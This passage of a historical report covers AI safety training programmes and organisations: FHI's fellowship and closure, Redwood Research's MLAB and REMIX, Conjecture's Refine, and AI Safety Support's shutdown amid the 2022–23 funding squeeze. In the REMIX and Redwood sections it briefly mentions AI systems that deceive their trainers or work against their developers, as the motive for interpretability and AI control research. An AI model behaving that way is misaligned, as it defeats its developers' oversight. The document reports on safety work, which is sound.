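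### The summer fellowship of 2020

FHI also took over a shorter programme, a summer research fellowship, from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement for using evidence to do as much good as possible. The centre had run the fellowship in 2018 and 2019 but wanted to stop. Research scholars had already helped run it, so some of the people and experience moved to FHI with it.

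Hadshar and Eliana Lorch organised FHI's version. Early in 2020 they began planning to bring fellows to Oxford, but had to move the programme online because of the pandemic. About 300 people applied, compared with about 90 the year before. The organisers interviewed around 50 and accepted 27, compared with the 11 fellows the Centre for Effective Altruism took in 2019. The fellows worked from home for six weeks from 13 July.

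Thirteen fellows worked on AI governance (the rules and institutions that might steer AI), but only three on technical AI safety. Five studied macrostrategy, FHI's name for research into which actions matter most for the distant future, four worked on biosecurity, and two worked on other policy questions. Eighteen volunteer mentors from FHI, MIRI, OpenAI and elsewhere supervised 24 of the fellows.

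Neither organiser had been enthusiastic about a remote fellowship, but both were pleasantly surprised. On average, fellows rated it 8.6 out of 10 compared with what they would have done otherwise. They particularly valued their mentors and the introductions to FHI researchers. Hadshar had arranged about 80 introductions, which took a lot of time but seemed worth it. A shared online office was almost useless, and the organisers thought it had discouraged fellows from setting up something better. They also concluded that plenty of researchers were willing to mentor, and that there were more good applicants than they had expected.

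Fifteen fellows reported some difficulty with their mental health during the six weeks, and the organisers considered three of these cases significant. Four fellows thought the fellowship had contributed, and two of them said this was because the work was so open-ended that they did not know what success would look like. Their complaint resembles the research scholars' complaint about lack of structure. Thirteen fellows said the programme had also helped them cope, mostly through individual conversations. The pandemic makes these figures hard to interpret.

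Hadshar and Lorch judged the fellowship worthwhile but not clearly an outstanding success. One fellow had found a paid research job with their mentor, and another had received two grants. But relative to its size, the 2020 group had produced fewer obvious successes than the 2019 group by the same point. The organisers expected most of the effects to appear later and planned to survey the fellows again after six months.

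After running the Summer Research Fellowship in 2020, FHI announced on the programme's website that applications would not open in 2021, but gave no reason. Cost is an unlikely explanation, because FHI had paid only the fellows' stipends. The two organisers had spent about 280 hours on the programme between them, and the mentors about 170. A hiring freeze would not necessarily have prevented a short programme for people on stipends, but it might have left too few staff to organise it or supervise fellows.

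### How the freeze worked

The Faculty of Philosophy froze hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) starting in 2020, according to both Sandberg and FHI's closing statement. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and attributes it to the university, but agrees that it meant no new staff or research scholars. FHI later negotiated occasional exceptions.

The faculty does not seem to have explained its decision publicly. The freeze began in 2020, so the pandemic is one possible reason, but neither Sandberg nor Ough suggests it, and it would not easily explain why FHI still had trouble hiring in 2022. Every former employee Ough interviewed believed that the freeze and other measures were meant to hold the institute back. They did not make the decision, but their belief is evidence of how bad relations had become.

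A hiring freeze was especially damaging to the Research Scholars Programme because its posts expired after two years. The first scholars' contracts ran out in autumn 2020, and the second cohort's would have ended during 2021. In most years, FHI needed permission for eight to ten new contracts to maintain the programme's size. Without it, the programme would disappear within two years of its last intake, even if nobody dismissed a scholar or decided to close it. The two cohorts may have made up nearly half of FHI's staff at its peak of about 40.

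FHI had chosen to give short contracts to other staff as well as to scholars. Sandberg explains that the university made it practically impossible to dismiss anyone, so a contract of two or three years let FHI take a chance on an unusual candidate. FHI offered extensions to only about 30 percent of the people it hired. This policy worked while FHI could replace those who left, but once hiring stopped, it lost many of its junior researchers as their contracts expired.

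The timing was particularly bad for the third cohort. Applications closed on 14 September 2020, and FHI planned to interview the final candidates from 6 to 8 October, shortly before or during the freeze. There is no account of whether the eight posts went ahead. CJLPA's *Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti* describes both men as research scholars at FHI but does not give their start dates. Neither is among the eight named leavers of 2020. They might have belonged to the 2019 cohort, joined in 2021 as planned, or come in through one of the exceptions.

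FHI intended to continue the programme. In a later notice on the programme's website, it said that applications should open in 2021, but that the date was uncertain, partly because of the pandemic. The notice did not mention the freeze. It may refer to a further cohort or to a second attempt at recruiting the third. According to Sandberg, FHI lost the ability to update its website in 2022, so an invitation to sign up for news of the next round stayed online long after another round was likely.

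Lack of money cannot explain why the programme stopped. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant to FHI, worth £13.3 million, was then the largest donation in the Faculty of Philosophy's history. Sandberg writes that a large part remained unspent, first because the faculty had limited administrative capacity to hire and then because of the freeze. He does not say how much was left or what happened to it. Open Philanthropy had made part of the money conditional on successful hiring, so some of it may never have reached Oxford.

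There was also money specifically for newcomers. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* records $939,263 for new doctoral posts. This was in addition to the funder's grants for research scholars in 2020 and 2021, the last of which it recommended after the freeze had begun. It is unclear how much of this money FHI could use, since only the university could issue the contracts.

Cotton-Barratt, the programme's director, resigned in August 2021, about when the second cohort's contracts were due to end. He later spoke to Ough about his resignation, but Ough does not quote him on why the programme ended. Neither Cotton-Barratt nor FHI seems to have stated directly why it took no further cohort. The freeze is still by far the most likely cause. FHI's history and Ough's reporting agree on its timing and effects, and each cohort required new posts, which the freeze banned.

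### The Centre for the Governance of AI leaves Oxford

FHI's largest team, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), avoided the freeze by leaving the university. It began as an AI governance programme that the political scientist Allan Dafoe started at FHI in 2017. The EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* dates GovAI's independence to June 2021.

Sandberg says GovAI left to escape the faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. GovAI's explanation at the time was more specific. Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, the university would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI could not remain an Oxford research centre without him. Its staff had already considered setting up a nonprofit, partly because they expected much less administrative work, and most of the centre's members were based outside Oxford anyway. The two accounts are fairly compatible, since Dafoe's new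 job determined when GovAI left and the restrictions gave its staff less reason to look for a way to stay.

GovAI continued to receive money from its funders after it left. By July 2022 it had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy and more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It also planned to do more to bring people into the field, because it had more flexibility as a nonprofit. The Research Scholars Programme might also have survived by leaving, although it would have lost some of its benefits. One scholar had listed the university affiliation among them, and FHI's status as part of Oxford helped it obtain visas. There is no published account of anyone trying to move the programme separately.

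### Why relations with the faculty broke down

FHI blamed what Sandberg calls a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". In his best-known example, FHI needed 308 more emails to spend a small grant after both the funder and the university had approved it. It was also nearly impossible to hire senior researchers whose subject belonged to another faculty, which was a serious problem for an institute that wanted to combine disciplines.

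The delays also affected work during the pandemic. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at FHI, had led a project forecasting the spread of COVID-19 and wanted to extend it to the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered to pay, but the university found it too difficult to accept the grant and hire outside software engineers, so the expansion never happened. In a longer version of his article, published in *The Misfit Prodigy*, Ough (2025) adds that FHI once lost a new employee because the faculty was slow.

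Other former staff thought FHI was partly to blame for the trouble. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The university criticised staff for travelling without risk assessments and for using Gmail instead of Outlook. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. These were small offences, but FHI had grown larger than the faculty responsible for it and employed more non-philosophers than philosophers. Niel Bowerman, its assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued ideas that might improve the world.

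FHI also tried to bypass the faculty by asking Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to press the university's vice-chancellor to give it more independence. Staff told Ough that this was badly received. In his resignation letter, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with staff and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter eventually reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there. Bostrom thought it was well-meant but said it had set FHI back administratively by about a year.

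Sandberg concedes much of this. He writes that FHI put too little effort into university politics, several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would understand what it told them, and kept working informally for too long as it grew. His admission carries some weight because the rest of his history is so favourable to FHI.

The faculty's side is much less well documented. Several former staff said relations had worsened after Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018, but Timpson declined to comment. The university answered Ough's detailed questions with only a general statement. It said it regularly considered the best structures for research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It also acknowledged the institute's important contribution and said it expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work.

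Two comparisons suggest that Oxford University's Faculty of Philosophy was not simply hostile to donor-funded institutes. The Global Priorities Institute, which worked on some of the same large questions as FHI in a more conventional academic style, was still part of the faculty when Ough published his article in November 2024. The faculty also opened the Institute for Ethics in AI in February 2021, during the freeze on FHI, with money from the financier Stephen Schwarzman. The second comparison is weaker, since the university had announced that institute in 2019. Still, the faculty could evidently work with institutes that resembled FHI in some ways, which makes FHI's own conduct a more important part of the explanation.

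### From the freeze to closure

By June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior administrative posts, left that month after working days of up to 22 hours. The faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator who worked only a fraction of her hours. Exhaustion therefore contributed to FHI's decline, but much of that exhaustion came from trying to run the institute under the restrictions.

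FHI's reputation suffered too. In 2022 some staff travelled to the Bahamas, where Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was planning large donations for work on the long-term future. The fraud behind FTX's collapse damaged people and organisations associated with him. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He had learnt that a critic was about to make it public. Some FHI staff thought the apology insensitive.

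The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated. He could not contact his colleagues, and staff told Ough that the university refused to discuss FHI's future with them because that was a matter for the director. In August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to work.

Senior staff had meanwhile looked for ways to save the institute. They considered appointing a chief executive to take over management from Bostrom, joining one of Oxford's colleges or leaving the university. They also talked to the Faculty of Physics about a transfer. Some suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging this plan, but Ough reports no evidence for it. Staff had been reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford. Bostrom later told Ough that he wished he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020.

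In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts. Communication was still poor in March 2024, when the AI researcher Lewis Hammond learnt of the closure from a university IT worker who told him he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg thought it could have achieved far more, but he took some comfort that it had not outlived its purpose.

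Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, reported the closure under the headline *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, which readers could easily have taken to mean that the controversy had caused it. Bostrom said the university told him that it lacked the administrative capacity to manage FHI and, when he asked about the email, that it had played no part. Oxford has not disputed his account. The email may have left FHI with fewer allies in the university, but it became public more than two years after the hiring freeze began, so it cannot explain why the Research Scholars Programme had stopped recruiting.

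## Redwood Research's bootcamps and Conjecture's Refine: programmes tied to one organisation's research

FHI lost its scholars' programme because its host university stopped hiring. Two younger organisations, Redwood Research in Berkeley and Conjecture in London, had no host university. Their own researchers designed the entry programmes, taught them and decided whether to run them again. This gave newcomers close contact with working researchers, but took time away from the research itself.

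Redwood is a nonprofit that began in 2021 and does experimental work on AI safety. It ran the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) twice in 2022, then a month-long research programme called REMIX the following winter. Conjecture, an AI company, ran a research incubator called Refine once, in the autumn of 2022. None of these programmes appears to have run since.

### MLAB

Buck Shlegeris, who had recruited programmers for MIRI through the AIRCS workshops, co-founded Redwood Research. By October 2021 Redwood had ten staff and wanted to become a large research lab. About three and a half years later, in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* with Greenblatt, Shlegeris recalled that Redwood had been competing for hires with Anthropic, then a new AI company, and had hoped to become the obvious place for AI safety researchers to work.

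Shlegeris had three motives for the bootcamp and weighted them about equally. Some participants might do safety research at Redwood, some might do it elsewhere, and others might use what they had learnt in other work he considered valuable. He put about 70 percent of the emphasis on helping people already interested in AI safety to get jobs and do them better, and the rest on persuading people who would otherwise have done something else.

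The format came from his own experience. At 19 he had moved to the United States to attend App Academy, a coding bootcamp where many of the students were older people trying to leave careers that had gone badly. They worked extremely hard, and someone was always nearby to help when they got stuck on a programming problem. He wanted to recreate that atmosphere for machine learning.

Redwood held the first MLAB in Berkeley in January 2022, organising it with Lightcone, the nonprofit behind LessWrong. In its invitation to the second MLAB, Redwood reported that the first had 28 participants. Shlegeris later remembered about 40 people and a date of December 2021, but the invitation is more reliable because Redwood wrote it within a few months of the event. He may have confused the first run with the second, for which Redwood planned 40 participants.

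The course lasted three weeks. Participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week, and had daily lectures and readings. In the exercises, they built many small pieces of machine-learning software in a carefully planned order, whereas other courses might have had them read papers or reproduce a whole study. Shlegeris believed people learnt much faster this way because they found out sooner whether they had understood something. Each day had more material than some participants could finish, and Redwood told applicants that it cared more about deep understanding than about completing every exercise.

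MLAB was for people new to machine learning, but applicants had to be strong programmers and know about a year of university-level applied mathematics. Participants would use Jacobian matrices, which record how each output of a function changes with each input, and tensor diagrams, which show how large arrays of numbers combine. Redwood selected people through a form, online tests and a conversation with staff, and strongly favoured those who wanted to work on AI alignment or another cause within effective altruism. It had many more applicants than places for the first run.

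Redwood paid for travel, housing and food, and paid the teaching assistants a competitive salary. Assistants had to either know the material already or have a free month beforehand to study it. Participants worked at Constellation, a shared office that Redwood ran, where they could have lunch with staff from Open Philanthropy, MIRI and other organisations. For newcomers to the field, meeting these people may have been nearly as useful as the lessons.

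The first MLAB was a very effective way to recruit. Redwood, which had employed ten people the previous October, hired three participants and three teaching assistants. It also made an offer to a fourth participant, who took a job outside alignment. About two-thirds of the participants were students who could not start work immediately, which left about nine who could. If all four offers went to people in that group, Redwood tried to hire nearly half of them.

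MLAB affected Redwood's research through its teachers as well as its students. Ryan Greenblatt, who spoke with Shlegeris on the podcast, came to Redwood around December 2021 to write course material for the bootcamp and work as a teaching assistant. He stayed as a researcher and later led much of the work that replaced interpretability at Redwood.

For the second MLAB, due to start around 15 August 2022, Redwood planned to teach transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, more systematically. Its staff had studied how transformers work in the months since the first course and had many more opinions about them. They expected about half the participants to be working professionals, so more participants than before would be able to take a job soon afterwards. The course went ahead, but Redwood does not seem to have published hiring figures for it.

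Participants rated the first course highly. Many had worried that they already knew too much, but were surprised by how much of the material was useful. One person who attended in the summer was very impressed by the quality but learnt only a moderate amount, and would have gained much more a year or two earlier.

Years later, Shlegeris thought that many MLAB participants, perhaps most, were working on AI safety, though he acknowledged that plenty of them would have done so anyway. His best example of a changed career was a young trader at a well-known firm who had told the organisers that he was very unlikely to give up his salary for safety work. When Shlegeris met him again, he was working on safety at an AI company. AI companies had begun to pay extremely well in the meantime, so the trader might have moved without the course.

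### REMIX

REMIX, the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment, ran for a month in the winter of 2022–23. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, step by step, how a neural network computes its outputs. Redwood Research hoped that this work would eventually let researchers distinguish a system that behaves well for the right reasons from one that behaves identically in training but is deceiving them.

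Participants studied particular behaviours of small language models. In an earlier, similar project, Redwood staff had examined how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the name Mary. They found a group of components that seemed mainly responsible. But when they removed the influence of those components, the model could still do the task surprisingly well, because other parts of the network changed their behaviour to compensate. A newcomer could easily have found a plausible explanation and missed this sort of complication.

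Redwood thought its method, causal scrubbing, could catch such mistakes. It starts with a precise hypothesis about which parts of a network matter for a behaviour and what each part computes. A program then replaces internal values in the network with values from other inputs, choosing replacements that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. If the network's performance gets much worse, the hypothesis is incomplete or wrong, but passing the test does not prove it correct.

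Redwood had previously hesitated to divide interpretability research among a large group because there was no clear standard for judging the results. Causal scrubbing was central to the case for bringing in many people at once, because Redwood's staff expected it to let them review everyone's explanations much more efficiently. They had also written a software library that let participants set up complicated experiments quickly.

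The programme was much more closely tied to Redwood's research than MLAB was. By default, participants would work on projects directed by Redwood's staff, and Redwood told applicants they did not need to bring research plans. Redwood wanted useful findings, people it might hire, and practice in running large collaborative projects, since AI safety might one day need a huge one.

It is harder to tell how well REMIX achieved these aims, because Redwood does not appear to have published an overall account of participants' results or the number of people it hired. Its leaders were losing confidence in interpretability at the time, and their views are much better documented than the programme's results.

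Shlegeris and Greenblatt said they had used causal scrubbing in late 2022 to score several published explanations of neural networks, including some they had believed, and that the scores were unimpressive. Greenblatt had meanwhile been studying how very small language models choose between "is" and "was". He found a great many minor rules that added to and subtracted from one another, and no simple summary of what the model was doing. He thought researchers often picked behaviours that were easy to explain and then overestimated how much of the network they understood.

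Shlegeris spent part of REMIX's week-long mid-programme holiday wondering whether mechanistic interpretability deserved so much effort, and became more sceptical. Greenblatt remembered that they had already been much more pessimistic before the programme began. Redwood's description of REMIX, however, called interpretability one of the most promising ways to help prevent an AI takeover. The leaders may still have believed that when they wrote it, and people seldom remember exactly when they gradually changed their minds. But participants had joined to help expand a line of research that its leaders were close to giving up.

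### The criticism of 2023

In March 2023 anonymous critics published a long assessment of Redwood, based partly on conversations with its current and former staff. They showed Redwood a draft first and made some corrections. Most of the assessment concerned Redwood's research and management, but it included a short, severe passage about REMIX.

The critics said that Redwood had temporarily brought in 30 to 50 junior people to apply its interpretability methods. They concluded from their conversations that many of the projects had too little research mentorship and had failed in ways that Redwood could have predicted and avoided. They also said that Redwood did not intend to pursue this research for more than another six months, and they doubted that a training programme for it had been worthwhile, even on optimistic assumptions.

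The ratio of newcomers to researchers gives the complaint some support. Redwood's research team had 15 people at its largest, or 20 with interns. If every researcher supervised, each would have had two newcomers in a group of 30, or more than three in a group of 50. The ratio alone was not unusual, since MATS later had about four scholars to each mentor, but MATS also had full-time staff to organise the programme, and its scholars had longer than a month. Redwood's researchers had to teach new methods, direct the projects and judge the results in a few weeks, while having doubts of their own.

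The critics later estimated that as much as 25 to 30 percent of Redwood's spending had gone on expanding projects, including REMIX, before it had a research plan it was confident in. They did not say how much of this went on REMIX. They conceded that rapid expansion had been easier to defend before FTX collapsed, when many people believed the field had more money than it could use. They suggested developing interpretability researchers instead through one-year grants of around $100,000 to 20 people early in their careers, with a monthly call from a mentor. This would have given the researchers more time than REMIX did, but even less supervision than the critics said REMIX had provided.

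The critics were also concerned about deference. They said a speaker at a separate machine-learning camp in Berkeley that winter had told participants that only Paul Christiano had a good research plan, and that the best thing they could aim for was a job at Redwood. Christiano advised Redwood and sat on its board. The critics compared this with how people had talked about MIRI at AIRCS and CFAR workshops, where newcomers had to trust researchers who published little. The speaker was not teaching at a Redwood programme, so this is weak evidence about MLAB or REMIX. But newcomers may well find it hard to question an organisation's research when it is training them and they hope to work there.

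The critics thought much better of MLAB. They cited its relative success and good reviews, and argued that Redwood could use the same recruiting skill to attract more experienced engineers.

The strongest defence of the training programmes came from someone at ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and later became METR. They said Redwood's community building, including MLAB and REMIX, had been the group's largest source of hires, accounting for three employees and two people on trial at the time. That count also covers people who had applied to Redwood or worked there, so it doesn't show how many had taken a course. The same person called MLAB the best teaching they had ever experienced, by a wide margin.

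The commenter disclosed being socially very close to Redwood, which is a reason for some caution about the praise but makes their criticism more credible. They described Redwood as a challenging place to work, often with little management, and recommended that it set aside time to help its employees develop. These remarks concerned staff, but they fit the complaint that REMIX participants received too little guidance.

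Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, replied that he shared many of the critics' concerns but disagreed with parts of what they wrote. He thought Redwood was producing too little research, largely because it had lacked the right structure and good enough management. His reply did not settle whether REMIX participants had been adequately supervised. The evidence suggests that Redwood's programmes helped other organisations find staff, and that REMIX was probably too large for the research and management behind it.

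### Why Redwood did not repeat them

Redwood does not seem to have explained publicly why it did not run a third MLAB or a second REMIX. Several causes are plausible, and they probably apply differently to the two programmes.

Redwood's change of research direction best explains the end of REMIX. The programme's methods, tools and projects all belonged to interpretability, which Redwood was leaving. Shlegeris later said that Redwood should not have done interpretability at all. During 2023 the organisation moved towards AI control, which seeks to limit the damage an AI system could do even if it were working against its developers. Redwood's leaders have explained this move publicly, but its connection with the end of REMIX is inferred.

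MLAB is a more difficult case, because its basic machine learning exercises would also have been useful for control research, and Redwood could have replaced the interpretability lessons. A more likely cause is that Redwood no longer needed so many recruits. By March 2023 about ten people had left through several rounds of layoffs and other departures, and the research team had shrunk from 15 to ten. The first MLAB had brought in six new staff, but recruitment mattered less once Redwood was cutting jobs. AIRCS had lost its purpose at MIRI in a similar way.

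The bootcamps also took up researchers' time. Shlegeris helped prepare the MLAB curriculum, and Greenblatt wrote material for it before he started research. The summer participant who admired the course's quality thought it was plausibly a distraction from Redwood's main work. In the discussion of the critique, Thomas wrote that most of the good Redwood expected to do depended on producing more valuable research per dollar than in the past. He didn't mention MLAB, but an organisation with that priority would need a strong reason to take its researchers away for several more weeks.

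One aim of REMIX had been to learn how to coordinate a large number of researchers, but Redwood later found a way of working that did not require this. Two or three people completed its first major project on AI control in about four months, which was unusually fast for Redwood. Greenblatt thought projects often went faster when a very small number of people took responsibility for everything, because they spent less time waiting for one another.

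There is less evidence that a lack of money was responsible. The FTX Future Fund had promised Redwood $6.6 million, which never arrived, but Redwood had received $20 million from Open Philanthropy and $1.27 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. About a third of its funding went to Constellation, though. REMIX also went ahead in the months after FTX collapsed. The missing grant may have made Redwood more careful about later programmes, but nobody involved appears to have said so.

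The critics reported a high rate of burnout at Redwood and several cases of staff taking unpaid leave. An exhausted team would have found it difficult to organise another residential course but, as with the missing grant, only the timing connects the burnout to the bootcamps.

### What happened to the teaching material

The MLAB exercises outlasted the course. The material was not public when Redwood announced the second run, and several readers asked for a copy to study alone. One was considering running an unofficial version in Finland. Organisers in Oxford planned a condensed two-week version for about ten people. The most important successor was ARENA, a safety engineering bootcamp that adapted MLAB's material.

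ARENA in turn made it easier for others to start bootcamps. In 2025 two organisers in Finland based a six-week programme for 12 people on its curriculum. One was a doctoral student in mathematics who had been accepted for ARENA's fifth programme, and the other was an undergraduate in computer science. On 13 May they decided to go ahead, and the programme started on 16 June. A month was hardly enough time to write a technical course, but using ARENA's exercises and computing setup let them concentrate on finding participants and money.

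The Finnish organisers could not reproduce the conditions that Shlegeris had valued most. For lack of money, they taught the first five weeks online and brought the group together only for a final week of research. They encouraged pair programming, but it happened only a few times because participants worked at different speeds and lived in time zones from East Asia to the west coast of North America. The participants managed fairly well alone, partly because language models had become good enough to help them when they got stuck. Such help, which the first MLAB group did not have, may have made a cheaper remote course more practical.

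The arrangement was also hard on the organisers. They were unpaid at first, and the doctoral student paid for computing in advance himself. The balance once ran out overnight, and several participants lost some of their work. A grant from Open Philanthropy arrived just before the final week and covered meals, some travel and small salaries. Redwood had an office and employed people who could teach the material. Its successors could use the exercises at much lower cost, but they had to find staff, funding and a venue themselves.

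### Refine

Conjecture wanted each newcomer in Refine to develop an approach that nobody else was pursuing, rather than have many newcomers apply one method, as Redwood did with REMIX. Refine focused on conceptual alignment research, in which researchers try to clarify, mostly through argument and theory, what makes AI systems hard to align and what sort of solution could work.

Adam Shimi, a researcher at Conjecture, set up Refine because he thought existing courses trained people to follow established researchers. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argued that the field needed far more approaches and that the available mentorship concentrated on a few existing ones. Refine, funded by the Long-Term Future Fund, was a three-month, fully paid fellowship in London for people who wanted to become independent researchers. It was meant to help them find an idea, develop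 it and raise money to continue. According to Conjecture, the first cohort ran from August to October 2022.

Shimi looked for resourceful people whose ways of thinking were unusual in the field. He taught them a little and gave them a lot of feedback on their ideas. Much of the teaching covered his views on how alignment differs from other scientific problems and how researchers should question their assumptions.

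A few weeks after the programme ended, he published a frank assessment, Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). There were five participants:

| What they were doing afterwards | Participants |
|---|---|
| Pursuing their own research ideas, none radically different from established ones | 2 |
| Still developing an idea | 1 |
| Working on a neglected opportunity in field-building | 1 |
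| Planning to learn more before working directly on alignment | 1 |

Shimi had wanted researchers with radically different plans of their own, and by that standard he scored the programme zero out of five. By most other measures it had gone well. All five participants said they would highly recommend it and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. They published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion. The forum's *Refine* page still lists some of them, including one that proposes treating AI safety like an ordinary problem in engineering safety. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end, although others were less complimentary. Some participants had already been working in alignment, so not all of that understanding came from Refine.

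The organiser's standard was very demanding. Few researchers in any field produce a fundamentally new approach in three months, and a count taken a few weeks after the programme would have missed any idea that looked conventional at first but became more original later. Still, he judged the programme by its original aim when he could have emphasised the participants' enthusiasm, which is unusual.

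Shimi thought several of his own decisions had made success less likely. He had advertised mainly on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and people interested in rationality, so the applicants were similar in many ways and unlikely to include a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strictly for people who wanted to start conceptual research immediately, could tolerate the insecurity of independent work, generated their own ideas and could recognise their mistakes. Most participants did well on these points, but each needed to improve on at least one.

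Shimi also wished he had begun the programme with a broad survey of the field and exercises in finding faults with existing theories of alignment. Participants eventually understood the problem well, but only after much of their time had gone. Until then, he had to work out how their ideas related to alignment before he could help improve them.

In the same assessment, Conjecture announced that it planned no new group in the foreseeable future. It gave three reasons: running Refine properly would take more effort, MATS was already training conceptual researchers well and seemed willing to adopt some of Refine's ideas, and Shimi considered his own research at Conjecture more fundamental and more neglected than field-building.

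He had also come to doubt the original aim, because training people to find new approaches left the harder question of what someone would have to do to solve alignment to the next generation. He thought this might be sensible if there were plenty of time or if he had no ideas of his own, but he had a plan and preferred to work on it, especially since he believed he was worse at field-building than almost everyone he knew who did it.

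The reasons for ending Refine are therefore much clearer than those for ending Redwood's programmes. Shimi published his assessment on 24 November 2022, soon after FTX collapsed, but did not mention funding. His doubts were about the programme's purpose and the best use of his time. The critics who had written about Redwood later said that Refine seemed not to have achieved its goals, but they relied on his account, so they do not independently corroborate it.

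When a reader asked whether someone else should start a new version of Refine, Shimi replied that there was less need for one. He had created Refine partly because people outside the United States had no in-person programme, and because no programme spent much time on conceptual research. He said MATS and others were now filling those gaps. He had shared reading on the history of science with MATS's organisers, hoping its participants would learn how untidy most discoveries had been and how useful mistakes could be. He did not expect MATS to replace Refine's search for people from very different backgrounds. He thought PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into alignment, might do so, though it too had struggled to recruit from the social sciences.

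## AI Safety Support and the funding shortage of 2022 and 2023

AI Safety Support, which mainly helped newcomers find their way into the field, stopped in 2023 after running out of money. JJ Hepburn, who ran it, officially announced this on 30 July. He titled the announcement "Shutting down AI Safety Support" but called the decision an indefinite pause, because he thought the organisation might reopen one day, possibly under someone else.

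Hepburn had been waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Three days after his announcement, the LTFF disclosed how short of money it was.

### What AI Safety Support offered

Linda Linsefors, one of the organisers of AI Safety Camp, announced AI Safety Support in November 2020. The organisation surveyed people about obstacles to their careers in AI safety, and Linsefors responded to their answers in a post the following May. The EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)* page lists this post alongside advice on getting started independently and on applying to graduate school, and a piece called "The Application is not the Applicant". Judging by their titles, these posts were for people who did not yet have a supervisor or an employer in the field.

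Several users replied to AI Safety Support's closing announcement by describing how they had used its services. One had used the newsletter, the free health coaching, the fiscal sponsorship and the AI Alignment Slack, an online chat group, and relied on the organisation's page of links for an overview of the field. Another valued having someone friendly to talk to who could explain who was doing what. This person thought such help mattered most to newcomers without close ties to the field's inner circle, and that the need for it was less obvious inside that circle. These replies are a poor measure of how much good the services did, since people who got little from them had no reason to write.

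By July 2022 AI Safety Support had received $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $200,000 from the FTX Future Fund and $25,000 from EA Funds, the organisation that runs the LTFF. This total of $425,000 is about a fifth of what one MATS cohort later cost.

### How the collapse of FTX spread

Almost half of that money had come from the FTX Future Fund, which ended in November 2022, so AI Safety Support could not ask it for a renewal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was not a dependable alternative. Hepburn later said that it had funded him in one round but not in a later one, though he did not give dates for the rounds.

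The collapse also affected programmes that had never received money from FTX, because projects that lost one funder turned to the others. *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, published that August, reports that the fund (LTFF) received an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in the first months of 2023. FTX's collapse cannot explain the whole increase, since it happened late in 2022. The LTFF had also made it easier to apply by replacing its three rounds a year with a form that was always open.

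The fund had few people to read these applications. Its managers usually gave it between three and ten hours a week alongside other jobs, and EA Funds had only one full-time employee. Asya Bergal (2023), who chaired the LTFF, described the strain in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. The fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants in 2020. From March 2022 to March 2023, it received 878 and made 263. After FTX collapsed, more people applied, and each decision became harder and more important because applicants had fewer alternatives. At least one manager was also overwhelmed by work the collapse created.

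Some of the demand came from the success of other entry programmes. Oliver Habryka, another of the fund's managers, reported that many MATS participants were applying for grants to continue the research they had begun there, and he considered their applications urgent and better than usual. An advice service for newcomers therefore had to compete for money with people who had already got through a selective fellowship and had research to show.

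Donations to the LTFF had meanwhile been falling for a year, which its staff attributed partly to FTX and partly to the poor performance of technology shares and cryptocurrencies. Open Philanthropy, which had supplied 40 to 45 percent of the fund's money in 2022, was replacing its fixed grants with a temporary offer to give $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million over six months. EA Funds said that both organisations wanted the LTFF to become more independent, and that the end of the FTX Future Fund had strengthened that wish. The change made the fund's income less certain when applicants most needed it, though it may have been good for the field in the long run.

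EA Funds estimated the resulting gap in its announcement of the change. Near the end of August, two of its staff revised the estimate in a public appeal, Linch and calebp (2023), in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*. (The names are those under which Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh post.)

| LTFF, over six months | EA Funds' first estimate | Linch and calebp, 29 August |
|---|---|---|
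| Money the fund wanted to spend | $6 million | $6.2 million |
| Donations it expected | $720,000 | $700,000 |
| Matching money from Open Philanthropy | $1.44 million | $1.4 million |
| Shortfall | $3.84 million | $4.1 million |

The later estimate includes $200,000 for running costs and corrects a mistake about how much donors would need to give. EA Funds had calculated that another $1.27 million from the public would close the gap, but this assumed that Open Philanthropy would match all of it, which would have exceeded the $3.5 million limit on matching. Linch and calebp put the figure at $2 million.

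The LTFF had already become more selective at the end of 2022. Under its new standard, it would have refused 28 percent of the grants it made earlier that year. By the summer of 2023 it was still short of money. It was spending about $1 million a month and had $992,870 in reserve on 3 July. It put on hold roughly the weakest 40 percent of the applications that still met its standard, hoping to fund some of them after raising more money.

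### Waiting for the LTFF

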